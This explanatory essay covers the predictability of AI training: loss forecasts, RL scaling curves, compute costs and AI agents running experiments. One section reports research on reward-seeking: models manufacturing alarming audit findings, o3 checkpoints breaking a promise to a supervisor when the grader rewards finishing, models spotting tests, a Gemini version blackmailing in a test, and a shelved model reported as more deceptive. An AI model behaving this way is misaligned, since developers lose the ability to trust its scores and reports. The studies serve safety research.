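On smooth loss curves, a language model that could read the code did hardly better than a program given only the curve, because the curve's shape already contains most of the information needed to predict the loss. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that curves fitted to the first 120 billion tokens of a run closely predicted the loss at 200 billion for three of four learning rates. But the predictions were noticeably worse for the lowest rate, because the model was learning so slowly that its curve hadn't begun to level off.

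Rewards are noisier, so background knowledge helps more. A description of the experiment accounted for about a third of the best language model's lead over the curve-fitting methods. The shared runs, from the website Hugging Face, were hard to predict mainly because their owners had recorded so few measurements. When Zhao and colleagues cut the better-kept records down to similarly few measurements, with similar noise, they reproduced 95% of the gap between the two sets of runs in a test of how well any fitted curve could do.

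No method reliably spotted a run that was about to fail. The researchers mixed 100 failed runs with 200 similar healthy ones. When a failure was only 2% of the planned training away, the best language models ranked the failing run as riskier than a healthy one about three times in four, compared with half the time for guessing. When the methods had to raise alarms during training, with one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, the best general method caught 41% of the failures. A threshold on one measurement did better, but the researchers had also used that measurement in defining many of the failures.

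Forecasts could still save a lot of computing power in ordinary tuning. Suppose a team starts 12 runs with different settings, stops them all after 20%, and finishes only the one with the best forecast. It uses $0.2 + 0.8/12 \approx 27\%$ of the computing power needed for 12 complete runs. If the team doesn't trust its forecast and instead finishes the three runs that are ahead when it stops them, it uses 40%, which is 1.5 times as much.

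In a pilot study, Zhao and colleagues replayed ten sets of pretraining runs in this way, using forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On average, the gap between the chosen run and the best run was within 1% of the range of results in the set. A team that simply kept the current leaders would have had to finish a quarter of the runs in one collection and half in the other to do as well. Compared with that method, the forecasts saved 33.5% and 42.6% of the training budget, respectively. The sample is small, and the same approach brought no advantage for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

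The researchers also trained a set of small models themselves. In half of these runs, a change to the code took effect only after the part of the curve that the forecasters saw. Two language models read a description of the change and correctly picked the better run in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116. So these language models can predict some of the effect of a change on training, at least for a simple one, before a developer pays for the run.

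Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three similar runs cut its error in predicting loss curves by 39%, while letting a model write programs and search the literature mostly added little. This favours a company with a large archive of past experiments over a newcomer with equally good engineers.

### Predicted loss and predicted ability

People don't use a model for its loss, and a smooth fall in the loss can go with a sudden jump in what the model can do. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the model solves it only if it gets all ten right. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, its score is $p^{10}$:

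| Chance of getting a step right, $p$ | Loss per step, $-\ln p$ | Share of problems solved, $p^{10}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |

A team that saw only the first two rows might conclude that the model would never learn the task. Results on real tests can be even harder to predict. Lourie and colleagues cite a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale. On others, performance jumps suddenly as models grow, gets worse, or gets worse for a while and then recovers.

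Test scores are usually forecast in two steps, starting with a measure that improves smoothly as models grow. Marin first predicts how much probability a model will give to the correct answers, then converts that into a test score using an S-shaped curve fitted to many other models. In its smaller models, those probabilities improve steadily even while the scores stay near chance. OpenAI had also forecast GPT-4's success rate on a selection of programming problems, based on models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

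More recent work shows that test scores are partly predictable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a trained forecasting model with an average error of 2% on 66 tasks, 44% lower than that of S-shaped curves, though the models in its training data had at most a billion parameters. The gap in computing power between the small models and the target matters more for tasks where a model has to write out a solution. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) finds that forecasts of success rates on these tasks are useful only if the largest small model used at least about a hundredth of the target's computing power. Delphi forecast the loss across a larger gap, 300-fold.

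Later training can also raise a score above what pretraining alone would explain. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of models to estimate the best score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining. They fitted the estimates to older models and checked them on newer ones. The errors stayed below 2% on four of six tests, but newer models kept beating the old limit on mathematics, so a developer who relied on that forecast would have underestimated its next model's mathematics score.

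The objection is therefore right that a loss forecast isn't a forecast of ability, but the two are closely connected when models train on the same data. Lourie and colleagues point to evidence that such models have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even when their sizes and designs differ. The odd result from Gao and colleagues, in which a model had a lower loss but no better test scores, fits this evidence because the two models were trained on different text. A team can use loss more easily to choose between designs trained on the same data than to choose between datasets.

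Microsoft AI deals with this by measuring the loss on text that resembles the work it wants the model to do, such as private computer code and solutions to graduate-level science problems. It avoids test scores during pretraining because they depend on trivial details. A small model may have learned the answer to a multiple-choice question but be unable to pick the matching letter, and the invisible characters that end a line can change the score on a programming test.

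### When the recipe changes

All these forecasts depend on the large run resembling the small ones. In one of Li and Liu's tests, TabPFN predicted the loss of larger models trained on various mixtures of text. When they hid from TabPFN which mixture each model had used, the error rose nearly eightfold. Every mixture in the test had already appeared in smaller runs, and Li and Liu list new mixtures as an unsolved problem.

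At Microsoft, a test on a smaller model wrongly predicted which of two data mixtures would do better on science in a large, expensive training run. One mixture had extra science and mathematics, and the other was about half computer code. With a model of 5 billion active parameters (those used to process any one token), the science mixture did better on held-out science text. Microsoft then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, for about 20 trillion tokens. The science mixture led at first, but the code mixture overtook it about halfway through and finished ahead on science.

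The team's best explanation is that the science mixture relied too much on two highly repetitive sources, which made up 11.8% of that mixture and 0.3% of the other mixture. A small model could still learn from them, but a larger one soon learned what they contained.

Training computation is roughly proportional to active parameters times tokens. Each of these two runs therefore used about 44% as much computation as the main pretraining run of MAI-Thinking-1, which had 35 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, and together they used nearly as much as the main run. Few developers could spend that much computation to discover that their small experiments were misleading.

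Microsoft now pays closer attention to how a mixture's results change with model size, and limits how often any dataset repeats. When it tested its new shortlist with 2.8 times more computing power, the best mixture stayed the best. That was a small increase, given that the earlier mixtures had changed rank between models whose sizes differed almost fivefold. The main run was stable. The loss spiked several times early on but recovered, and nobody changed the training settings during the run.

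## Are reinforcement learning and the later stages of training as predictable?

Reinforcement learning (RL) and the later stages of training are only partly as predictable as pretraining. If an RL recipe trains stably, developers can fit a curve to the early part of a run and forecast the average score for the rest of it. But the published forecasts reach only two or three times as far as the data behind them, compared with 300 times for Marin's pretraining forecast. Developers also can't tell from these forecasts how the finished model will behave.

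The predictability of RL matters more than it used to because developers now put far more computing power into it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL for its R1-Zero model, only 3.75% of the computing power for pretraining. OpenAI used more than ten times as much computing power on RL for its reasoning model o3 as for the earlier o1.

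### Why a run is harder to forecast

Reinforcement learning had a reputation for erratic results before anyone trained a modern language model with it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Peter Henderson and colleagues tested algorithms that learn to control simulated robots. They ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The averages of the two groups looked like the results of two different algorithms.

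One reason is that the model produces its own training data. Pretraining text stays the same whatever the model has learned, but in RL every update changes the attempts the model will make next. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a central cause of instability. If a model happens to solve a few problems by one method early on, training makes that method more common, and the model then tries the alternatives less often.

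The scores also contain little information. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, an attempt at a mathematics problem could be about 14,000 tokens long, and the only feedback was a score of 1 if the answer was right or −1 if it was wrong. A pretraining text of the same length has 14,000 tokens to predict, each with its own correct answer.

Most current methods have the model try each problem several times and compare every score $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$:

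$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \bar r.$$

If four of 16 attempts are right, the average score is −0.5. Each correct attempt is then 1.5 above the average and each wrong one is 0.5 below it, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a hard problem 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 15\%$, so which hard problems the model learns from in a given step depends on luck.

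Rounding causes more trouble here than in pretraining. Developers usually generate attempts with one program, written for speed, and train the model with another. The two programs round differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities even when they use the same parameters. The training method relies on the ratio of those probabilities,

$$\rho = \frac{p_{\text{train}}}{p_{\text{gen}}},$$

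to correct for any updates to the model since it wrote the attempt. Rounding errors get mixed into that correction.

Rounding can cause surprisingly large differences between the two programs' probabilities. A model computes a score for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. A common 16-bit number format stores values between 16 and 32 only to the nearest eighth. If the two programs round an unlikely token's score to neighbouring eighths, the ratio is off by a factor of $e^{0.125} \approx 1.13$, even though the model hasn't changed. Some methods ignore any increase in the ratio beyond 1.2, so this error alone could account for most of the allowed increase. The remedy is to calculate the scores with 32-bit numbers in both programs.

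### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta when they did the work, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for an equivalent of the scaling laws used in pretraining. They mainly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with answers that a program could check. Every 100 steps, they had it try 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, 16 times each, and recorded the share of correct attempts. They fitted this curve:

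$$R - R_0 = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

$R$ is the pass rate after the run has used computing power $C$, and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing power at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The table gives values for $B = 2$, with an invented example in which the pass rate starts at 0.25 and the ceiling is 0.65.

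| Computing power | Share of the total gain | Pass rate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 50% | 0.45 |
| $2\,C_{\text{mid}}$ | 80% | 0.57 |
| $4\,C_{\text{mid}}$ | 94% | 0.63 |

The predicted ceiling depends heavily on the choice of formula. The researchers fitted a power law, the usual form in pretraining, to the first half of their longest run. This put the ceiling at 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. The S-shaped curve put the ceiling at 0.645, and the estimate stayed the same when they left out more of the early data.

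That run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000, and the pass rate in the second half stayed close to the forecast. They also trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, for 45,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 16,000 matched the rest.

These forecasts were easier than their length in GPU-hours makes them seem. With the published values for the longest run, $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}909$ and $B = 1.70$, the model had already made 93% of its total gain after 50,000 GPU-hours, and it reached 98% by the end. Predicting no further change in the pass rate would have been wrong by at most about 0.03. For Scout, the forecast covered only the range from about 90% to 98% of the total gain. The result is valuable because it shows that the run stayed stable and didn't get worse, but it is a weak test of whether the curve can predict large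 gains.

The curves are more useful for comparing recipes. With a batch size of 768, the fitted curve reached about 90% of its gain after 8,000 GPU-hours. With a batch size of 2,048, it had reached only about 37% of its gain by then, but its ceiling was higher, at 0.645 instead of 0.610. A team that compared the two pass rates at 8,000 GPU-hours would probably have chosen the smaller batch and ended up with a worse model. Fitting curves that early might not have prevented the mistake, because the run with the larger batch hadn't yet reached its midpoint and gave little evidence of where it would level off.

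To measure the noise, Khatri and colleagues ran their final recipe, ScaleRL, three times. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 either way, so they treated differences of less than 0.02 as noise. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but the spread is reassuringly small for a method with a reputation for being unpredictable.

By that standard, the 32-bit fix was a big improvement, raising the ceiling of an earlier version of the recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. But when the researchers removed it from the finished recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well without it, evidently because other changes had made training less sensitive to the mismatch. The fix still helped on Scout, the larger model. If the researchers had run the ablation only on the smaller model, they would have had reason to drop a fix that helped the larger one.

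Most of the other parts also affected speed more than the ceiling. The researchers took the finished recipe, reversed one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Nearly all the versions approached the same ceiling, some more slowly than others. This favors trial and refinement, because a team that gets one of these choices wrong mostly just needs more computing power to reach a similar result.

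### Where the forecasts stop working

The curve applies only to stable runs, and several runs became unstable. The team's original recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000. In both cases, the model's attempts had grown so long that many hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Once 10–15% of attempts were cut off this way, performance usually fell and didn't recover without intervention. Developers can at least track the share of attempts cut off during training.

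Another method, GSPO, sometimes diverged partway through a run. Restarting from a checkpoint fixed this on the smaller model but not on Scout, which failed again after repeated restarts. The researchers looked for a bug and found none. GSPO thus became unusable on the larger model, as we would expect if trial and refinement limited scaling. They avoided the problem by switching to CISPO, which was less sensitive to its settings and stayed stable on both models.

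Nearly all of this work was on mathematics, with a smaller test that added programming. More importantly, each forecast extended a run that had already begun. Khatri and colleagues leave it to future work to find a law relating results to model size and the amount of pretraining. A developer can therefore use half of an RL budget and forecast how the rest of the run will go, but can't yet use this method to predict a large model's results from those of small ones. Zhao and colleagues found in their forecasting test that rewards are harder to extrapolate than losses, even within a run.

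The ceiling $A$ applies only to one model, one set of problems and one recipe. Allowing the 8-billion-parameter model to write longer attempts raised its ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645. The larger Scout model had a ceiling of 0.710, and it overtook the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the RL computing power. When a run levels off, there is usually something left that the developer can change to try to raise the ceiling.

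### How many attempts per problem?

A developer with a fixed budget also has to decide how to spend it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours and three small open models to look for a rule. They measured the budget in attempts:

$$C = B_p \times n \times M,$$

where $B_p$ is the number of problems in each training step, $n$ is the number of attempts at each problem, and $M$ is the number of steps. With 32 problems per step, a budget of about a million attempts pays for 4,096 steps with 8 attempts per problem, or 64 steps with 512.

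They found that the best number of attempts per problem, $n$, rises with the budget and then levels off. Runs with few attempts per problem improved quickly but stopped improving sooner. On easy problems, 512 attempts gave the best results at the largest budgets, and 2,048 gave no further benefit. On hard problems, the best $n$ levelled off earlier and at a lower value.

Extra attempts make the model's success more consistent on problems it already solves about half the time, and give it a better chance of finding any solution to problems it almost never solves. At a success rate of 1%, increasing the number of attempts from 16 to 256 raises the chance of at least one success from 15% to 92%.

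Khatri and colleagues had found that the number of attempts per problem hardly mattered if the total batch size stayed the same. But they tested only 8 to 32 attempts, and most of the effect in *IsoCompute Playbook* comes from much larger numbers, so the two results are compatible.

The rule held only after the team had found a stable training recipe, which took a lot of trial and error. Training on easy problems worked best with two additions, one that encourages varied output and one that keeps the model close to its starting point, but these made training unstable on hard problems. The best number of attempts also depended on the model, the size of the dataset and the difficulty of the problems. Developers can therefore use the general form of Cheng and colleagues' rule, but each team still has to measure the numbers for its own model.

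### Small changes to a pretrained model

There is some evidence that RL changes models in simpler ways than you would expect from the messy training process. According to *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), a single pattern of change in the parameters accounts for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. This pattern grows roughly linearly during training, so the researchers could extrapolate it from early checkpoints and skip much of the run. In experiments with eight models and seven RL algorithms, this made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping over 96% of the reasoning performance.

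*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It reports that RL changes a model's internal features slightly and gradually, and mostly affects those related to formatting. When the researchers adjusted a few of those features directly, they recovered about 80% of the gain from RL. They conclude that RL mainly brings out what the model already learned in pretraining.

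If so, the limit on what an RL run can achieve depends largely on the pretrained model, and developers could raise that limit by pretraining a better one. Other researchers dispute this, and the same paper cites work in which longer RL training extended what a model could solve. The answer may well depend on how long developers train and on what problems, and findings from short runs may not hold for the much larger runs at leading companies.

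### A good score for the wrong reason

All these forecasts concern the score, and a model can score well without doing what its developers wanted. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes training Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 to investigate other AI models and uncover hidden bad behaviour. The researchers first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and then for correctly identifying behaviour that they had planted. Both schemes failed, because the model learned to manufacture alarming findings or to present conclusions it hadn't established.

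The third scheme worked better. A judge compared two investigations of the same target and rewarded the better one, and half of the training used harmless targets to discourage false alarms. The small model then scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6. Rosu and Wang found this scheme by trial and refinement, and they could correct the first two schemes only because they read what the model was doing.

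Some failures may not show up in a model's scores. Suppose one model does what its developers intend, while another works out what the grader (the program that scores its attempts) will reward and does that. Both get the same score whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell such models apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model had learned about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed too.

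The researchers first tested a harmless preference, coding style. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style and users prefer another. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy used the style that its training documents attributed to the grader, the researchers called the model reward-seeking.

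They first checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, though it had trouble with the one trained to please users. They then applied it to four checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more. The results changed much less between checkpoints when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

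In a further test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other set reversed the two preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
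|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise were about twice as high under the first set of documents as under the second, and the late checkpoint's were nearly 70 times as high. The late model could look very honest or very dishonest depending on what it had learned about its grader, and a developer could not tell this from its reward curve.

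The evidence comes from a single training run, and the trend was weak or mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks. The released o3 also had safety training, which these checkpoints lacked. Still, developers could use the method to measure a tendency at each checkpoint and, if it were growing, change the training before it finished. But four points from one run aren't enough to calculate how strong the tendency will be in the next model.

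### Towards a theory of trained behaviour

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to predict what the next model will be like. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. Under the framework, making training more varied without using more computing power favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

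To see how that could happen, suppose each round of training that rewards a habit makes it 10% more common relative to habits that aren't rewarded. If all 100 rounds use one type of task, a trick that works only on that task grows as fast as a general habit of working out what the grader rewards, so whichever was more common at the start stays more common. If the rounds are instead divided equally among ten types of task, each narrow trick is rewarded in ten rounds and the general habit in all 100. The general habit then grows $1.1^{90} \approx 5{,}300$ times as much as each trick, so it can start out thousands of times rarer and still end up more common.

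*Physics of RL*, a blog post about a simple mathematical model, reaches a similar conclusion. In that model, more varied training can make up for a lower starting rate of reward-seeking. This may not hold in real training, where a habit that an AI almost never tries may never earn a reward. But developers want varied training because it makes AI models useful for more things, so it would help them to know that it may also encourage reward-seeking.

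For now, a developer can use this to predict that a certain change to the training mix could encourage reward-seeking, but still has to train the model and measure how much. Apollo thinks the effort is necessary because tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do," as it wrote in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026).

Fine-tuning on examples can be just as hard to predict. Developers often have an existing model, known as the teacher, write the examples. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that deleting every example that shows a bad habit is often surprisingly ineffective at preventing that habit in the trained model. A version of Google's Gemini was confused about dates and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. For certain small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers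 removed these habits, but deleting the prompts didn't. Engels and Nanda don't know which features of the remaining examples passed the habits on.

Training that improves one model's behaviour doesn't reliably work on others either. OpenAI had reported that RL aimed at traits such as truthfulness improved a model on a wide range of alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the work on open models, using their own training data because OpenAI hadn't released its own. They reproduced the main result on one model with 20 billion parameters but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that newer models had less room to improve and needed better data, so the weaker results may be due more to the models and data than to the method.

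### When a flaw shows up at the end

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

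This is the compute-heavy case from the earlier restart calculation, in which a team discovers a flaw only in the finished model. The computing power needed to fix it depends on where the flaw began. If it came from post-training, OpenAI could have gone back to the pretrained model and repeated only the later stages. At DeepSeek-R1-Zero's proportions, repeating the RL would take less than 4% as much computing power as pretraining, though the share is probably much higher for newer models. If the flaw came from the pretraining data, OpenAI might have had to repeat nearly everything.

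Outsiders don't know which it was. OpenAI probably didn't start pretraining again after the tests, because the next model arrived so soon, but it may already have been working on GPT-6.2 Astra. Either way, users waited at most about two months longer for a new model than OpenAI had planned. A delay that long with every model would slow progress noticeably.

The episode isn't evidence of a ceiling, because OpenAI released a new model within weeks. If there were a ceiling, successive models would fail the same tests however the company changed the training. It's also unclear whether better forecasting would have prevented the failure, since OpenAI hasn't explained what caused it.

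However, the release of GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't prove that the underlying problem has gone away. A reward-seeking model may do well on alignment tests because it works out what the tests reward. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had to choose between code the grader would prefer and code the user would prefer. It recognised the choice as a test and submitted the code the user would prefer. If models get better at this, it will strengthen Nguyen's point that good scores can't show what a model will never do.

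Finding flaws earlier would reduce the cost. In November 2026, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, assessing models throughout training and afterwards. Among other things, they will examine whether training gives models an incentive to undermine OpenAI's controls.

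## Has trial and error slowed AI progress, and can AI systems take it over?

Trial and error hasn't visibly slowed AI progress. The best models have improved faster since late 2024 than before, though each advance seems to take more research computing than the last. AI systems now run many experiments themselves, but they are still worse than experienced researchers at judging which ideas are promising.

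If trial and error were already limiting AI progress, we would expect benchmark scores to rise more slowly, record-breaking models to come out less often, or each advance to take more experiments. Outsiders can check scores and release dates fairly well but can only estimate what companies spend on experiments.

### Scores and release dates

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI, which compiles the index, finds that the best score among ordinary language models rose by about 6 points a year, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Since then the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

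Records have also come more often. GPT-4 held the top score for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus beat it by a third of a point. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen reasoning models set records. The average time between those records fell from 65 days for the first six gaps to 41 days for the last six.

Claude Fable 5 set the June record of 162.5, and no model released by mid-August beat it. Then OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169, and Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, according to Epoch's newsletter that week. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in testing the model took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check.

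Epoch's trend line was at 168 that week and wouldn't have reached 174 until about April 2027. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, the record rose about twice as fast as the trend, which may be the start of another acceleration or just luck. Epoch's 90% range for a new record-holder at that date was about 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2's score was unusual but not extreme.

One weakness of the index is that it measures performance on benchmarks rather than real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. This gives more reason to doubt the level of the scores than their direction.

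Release dates can also be misleading, because companies work on several models at once. GPT-5.5 Pro set a record seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro, but The Decoder reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as the result of a two-year research effort. If projects took longer but companies ran more of them in parallel, the gaps between releases could stay the same or shrink.

In mid-2024 the record looked much more like evidence of a limit, because the best score had risen by only about 4 points in the 15 months since GPT-4. More pretraining didn't help much. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI's engineers had struggled with, scored 137.6 in February 2025, five points below a reasoning model OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. Scores began rising faster because developers had found something other than pretraining to scale. Trial and refinement ended the slowdown, but nobody could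 have planned when that discovery would happen.

### The rising price of a point

Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. It used press reports for the company's total computing costs and estimated the cost of the final run for each model released between April 2024 and March 2025. The rest of the spending included "derisking runs," the large trial runs that come before a final run.

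Epoch also has a projection for 2025, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows each year's spending alongside the rise in OpenAI's best score on the index during that year.

| Year | Computing for research and development | OpenAI's best score, start to end of year | Cost per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $5 billion | 126.2 to 142.7 | about $300 million |
| 2025 | about $9 billion (projected) | 142.7 to 155.1 | about $730 million |

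The cost of a point more than doubled, and it probably rose again in 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing that year, roughly three times its 2025 budget, though this includes the cost of serving users. By November, OpenAI's best score had risen by about 19 points, one and a half times the previous year's gain. If the share spent on research stayed the same, a point cost about twice as much as in 2025.

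These figures are rough. Some of one year's spending pays for the next year's models, and gaining a point may be harder at 150 than at 130. The 2024 gain also includes the jump from the first reasoning models, which makes 2025 look worse. But a dollar buys more computing each year, so the computing used per point has probably risen even faster than the cost.

Rising cost fits the argument for a limit, but scaling laws predict it whatever method developers use. Studying companies that can copy others is one way to isolate the cost of searching. A company behind the leaders can read their papers, study their models and skip ideas others have already rejected, so it should be able to use a larger share of its computing for final training runs. Denain and Wu tested this with MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their accounts before going public. Over about a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on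 computing for research and development, and Z.ai spent $216 million.

MiniMax seems to fit the prediction, since the share of its spending that went to final runs was more than twice OpenAI's. It also had unusual help, since Anthropic says MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to learn from. But Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models. Data from three companies, with wide margins of error, can't settle the question. If more companies' shares proved close to OpenAI's, that would suggest that knowing what worked for somebody else saves a company surprisingly little experimenting.

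Experiments' share of spending also overstates their share of computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final training run, because jobs fail and engineers stop to find bugs.

### Why GPT-5 was a smaller run than GPT-4.5

The best evidence that experiments have held back scaling comes from GPT-5. OpenAI had typically used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT model than for the one before, but it probably used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this partly to post-training having become a much more efficient use of compute.

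Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more computing power for pretraining than for post-training. Epoch estimates that new reasoning methods in post-training let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. It gives the example of a model that costs $202 million, with $200 million spent on pretraining and $2 million on ordinary post-training. If the $2 million went to the new methods instead, the developer could get about the same performance with $20 million of pretraining, for a total of $22 million.

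That explains why OpenAI could manage with a smaller run, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and get something better still. Epoch says the methods weren't mature enough. Making them work on a larger model would have taken more tests, each more expensive because the model costs more to run. OpenAI also lacked enough suitable training data and faced pressure from competitors to release something soon. So it scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as it could.

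This is close to what a sceptic would predict. A developer had a promising recipe and the chips for a larger run, but couldn't run the experiments needed to make the recipe work at that scale. However, Epoch is inferring this from outside the company, and the developer may also have chosen a smaller model partly because it is cheaper to serve.

GPT-5 used a smaller training run than GPT-4.5 but scored 12 points more and set a new record. OpenAI's research budget was also growing while its flagship run shrank, so the company could afford more experiments close to full size. The argument for a limit assumes that full-scale trials become rarer as models grow. For a while, developers avoided that by not making their best models much larger. Epoch notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, although the largest runs were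 growing fivefold each year.

Developers can't indefinitely avoid the trade-off between the size of a training run and the number of trials. By one estimate that Epoch cites, they were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it within eight months. Once the two are equal, tripling post-training compute doubles the compute for the whole run, and the trade-off returns. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

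### What continued growth can't tell us

Trial and error had not brought AI progress to a halt by late 2026, but it may have slowed progress. We can't rule that out, because nobody can observe how the same decade would have gone with a good theory of deep learning.

Growing budgets can also hide falling efficiency. OpenAI's spending on research computing rose by 80% between 2024 and 2025. If failed experiments and misleading small tests had cut the progress it got from each dollar by 40%, its models would still have improved 8% faster than before, since $1.8 \times 0.6 = 1.08$. An outsider who looked only at the scores would see no slowdown, but a company with the same loss of efficiency and a flat budget would have progressed 40% more slowly.

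We can put a rough upper bound on the waste. If a perfect theory had made all of OpenAI's 2024 experiments unnecessary, and the company had put all $5 billion into final runs, those runs would have been about ten times larger. At the historical growth rate of four- to fivefold a year, that is about a year and a half of growth in scale.

The true waste must be smaller than this bound, because part of the money paid for training data and other things that any developer needs. But the bound counts only the money a theory would save, not the discoveries it might lead to, such as a far better design that nobody thinks to try. The loss from missed discoveries could be much larger, and it would not appear in any company's accounts.

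### How much of the work AI systems already do

AI agents, models that can use a computer to carry out long tasks, now do much of the experimenting. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of the tasks that the company's researchers gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

How well AI agents perform depends heavily on the task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for inference, the software that runs a finished model for users. Monitoring is the sort of work that used to wake engineers at night, so agents may be taking over some of the least scalable parts of AI development first.

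The 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, not of all research. Researchers presumably don't delegate tasks they expect an agent to fail. They may also delegate harder tasks as agents improve, in which case the figure understates the improvement. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which covers the same results, adds that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI's success rates also exclude tasks with an uncertain outcome.

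In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. But The Rundown AI points out that the company also had more chips by then, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from AI agents.

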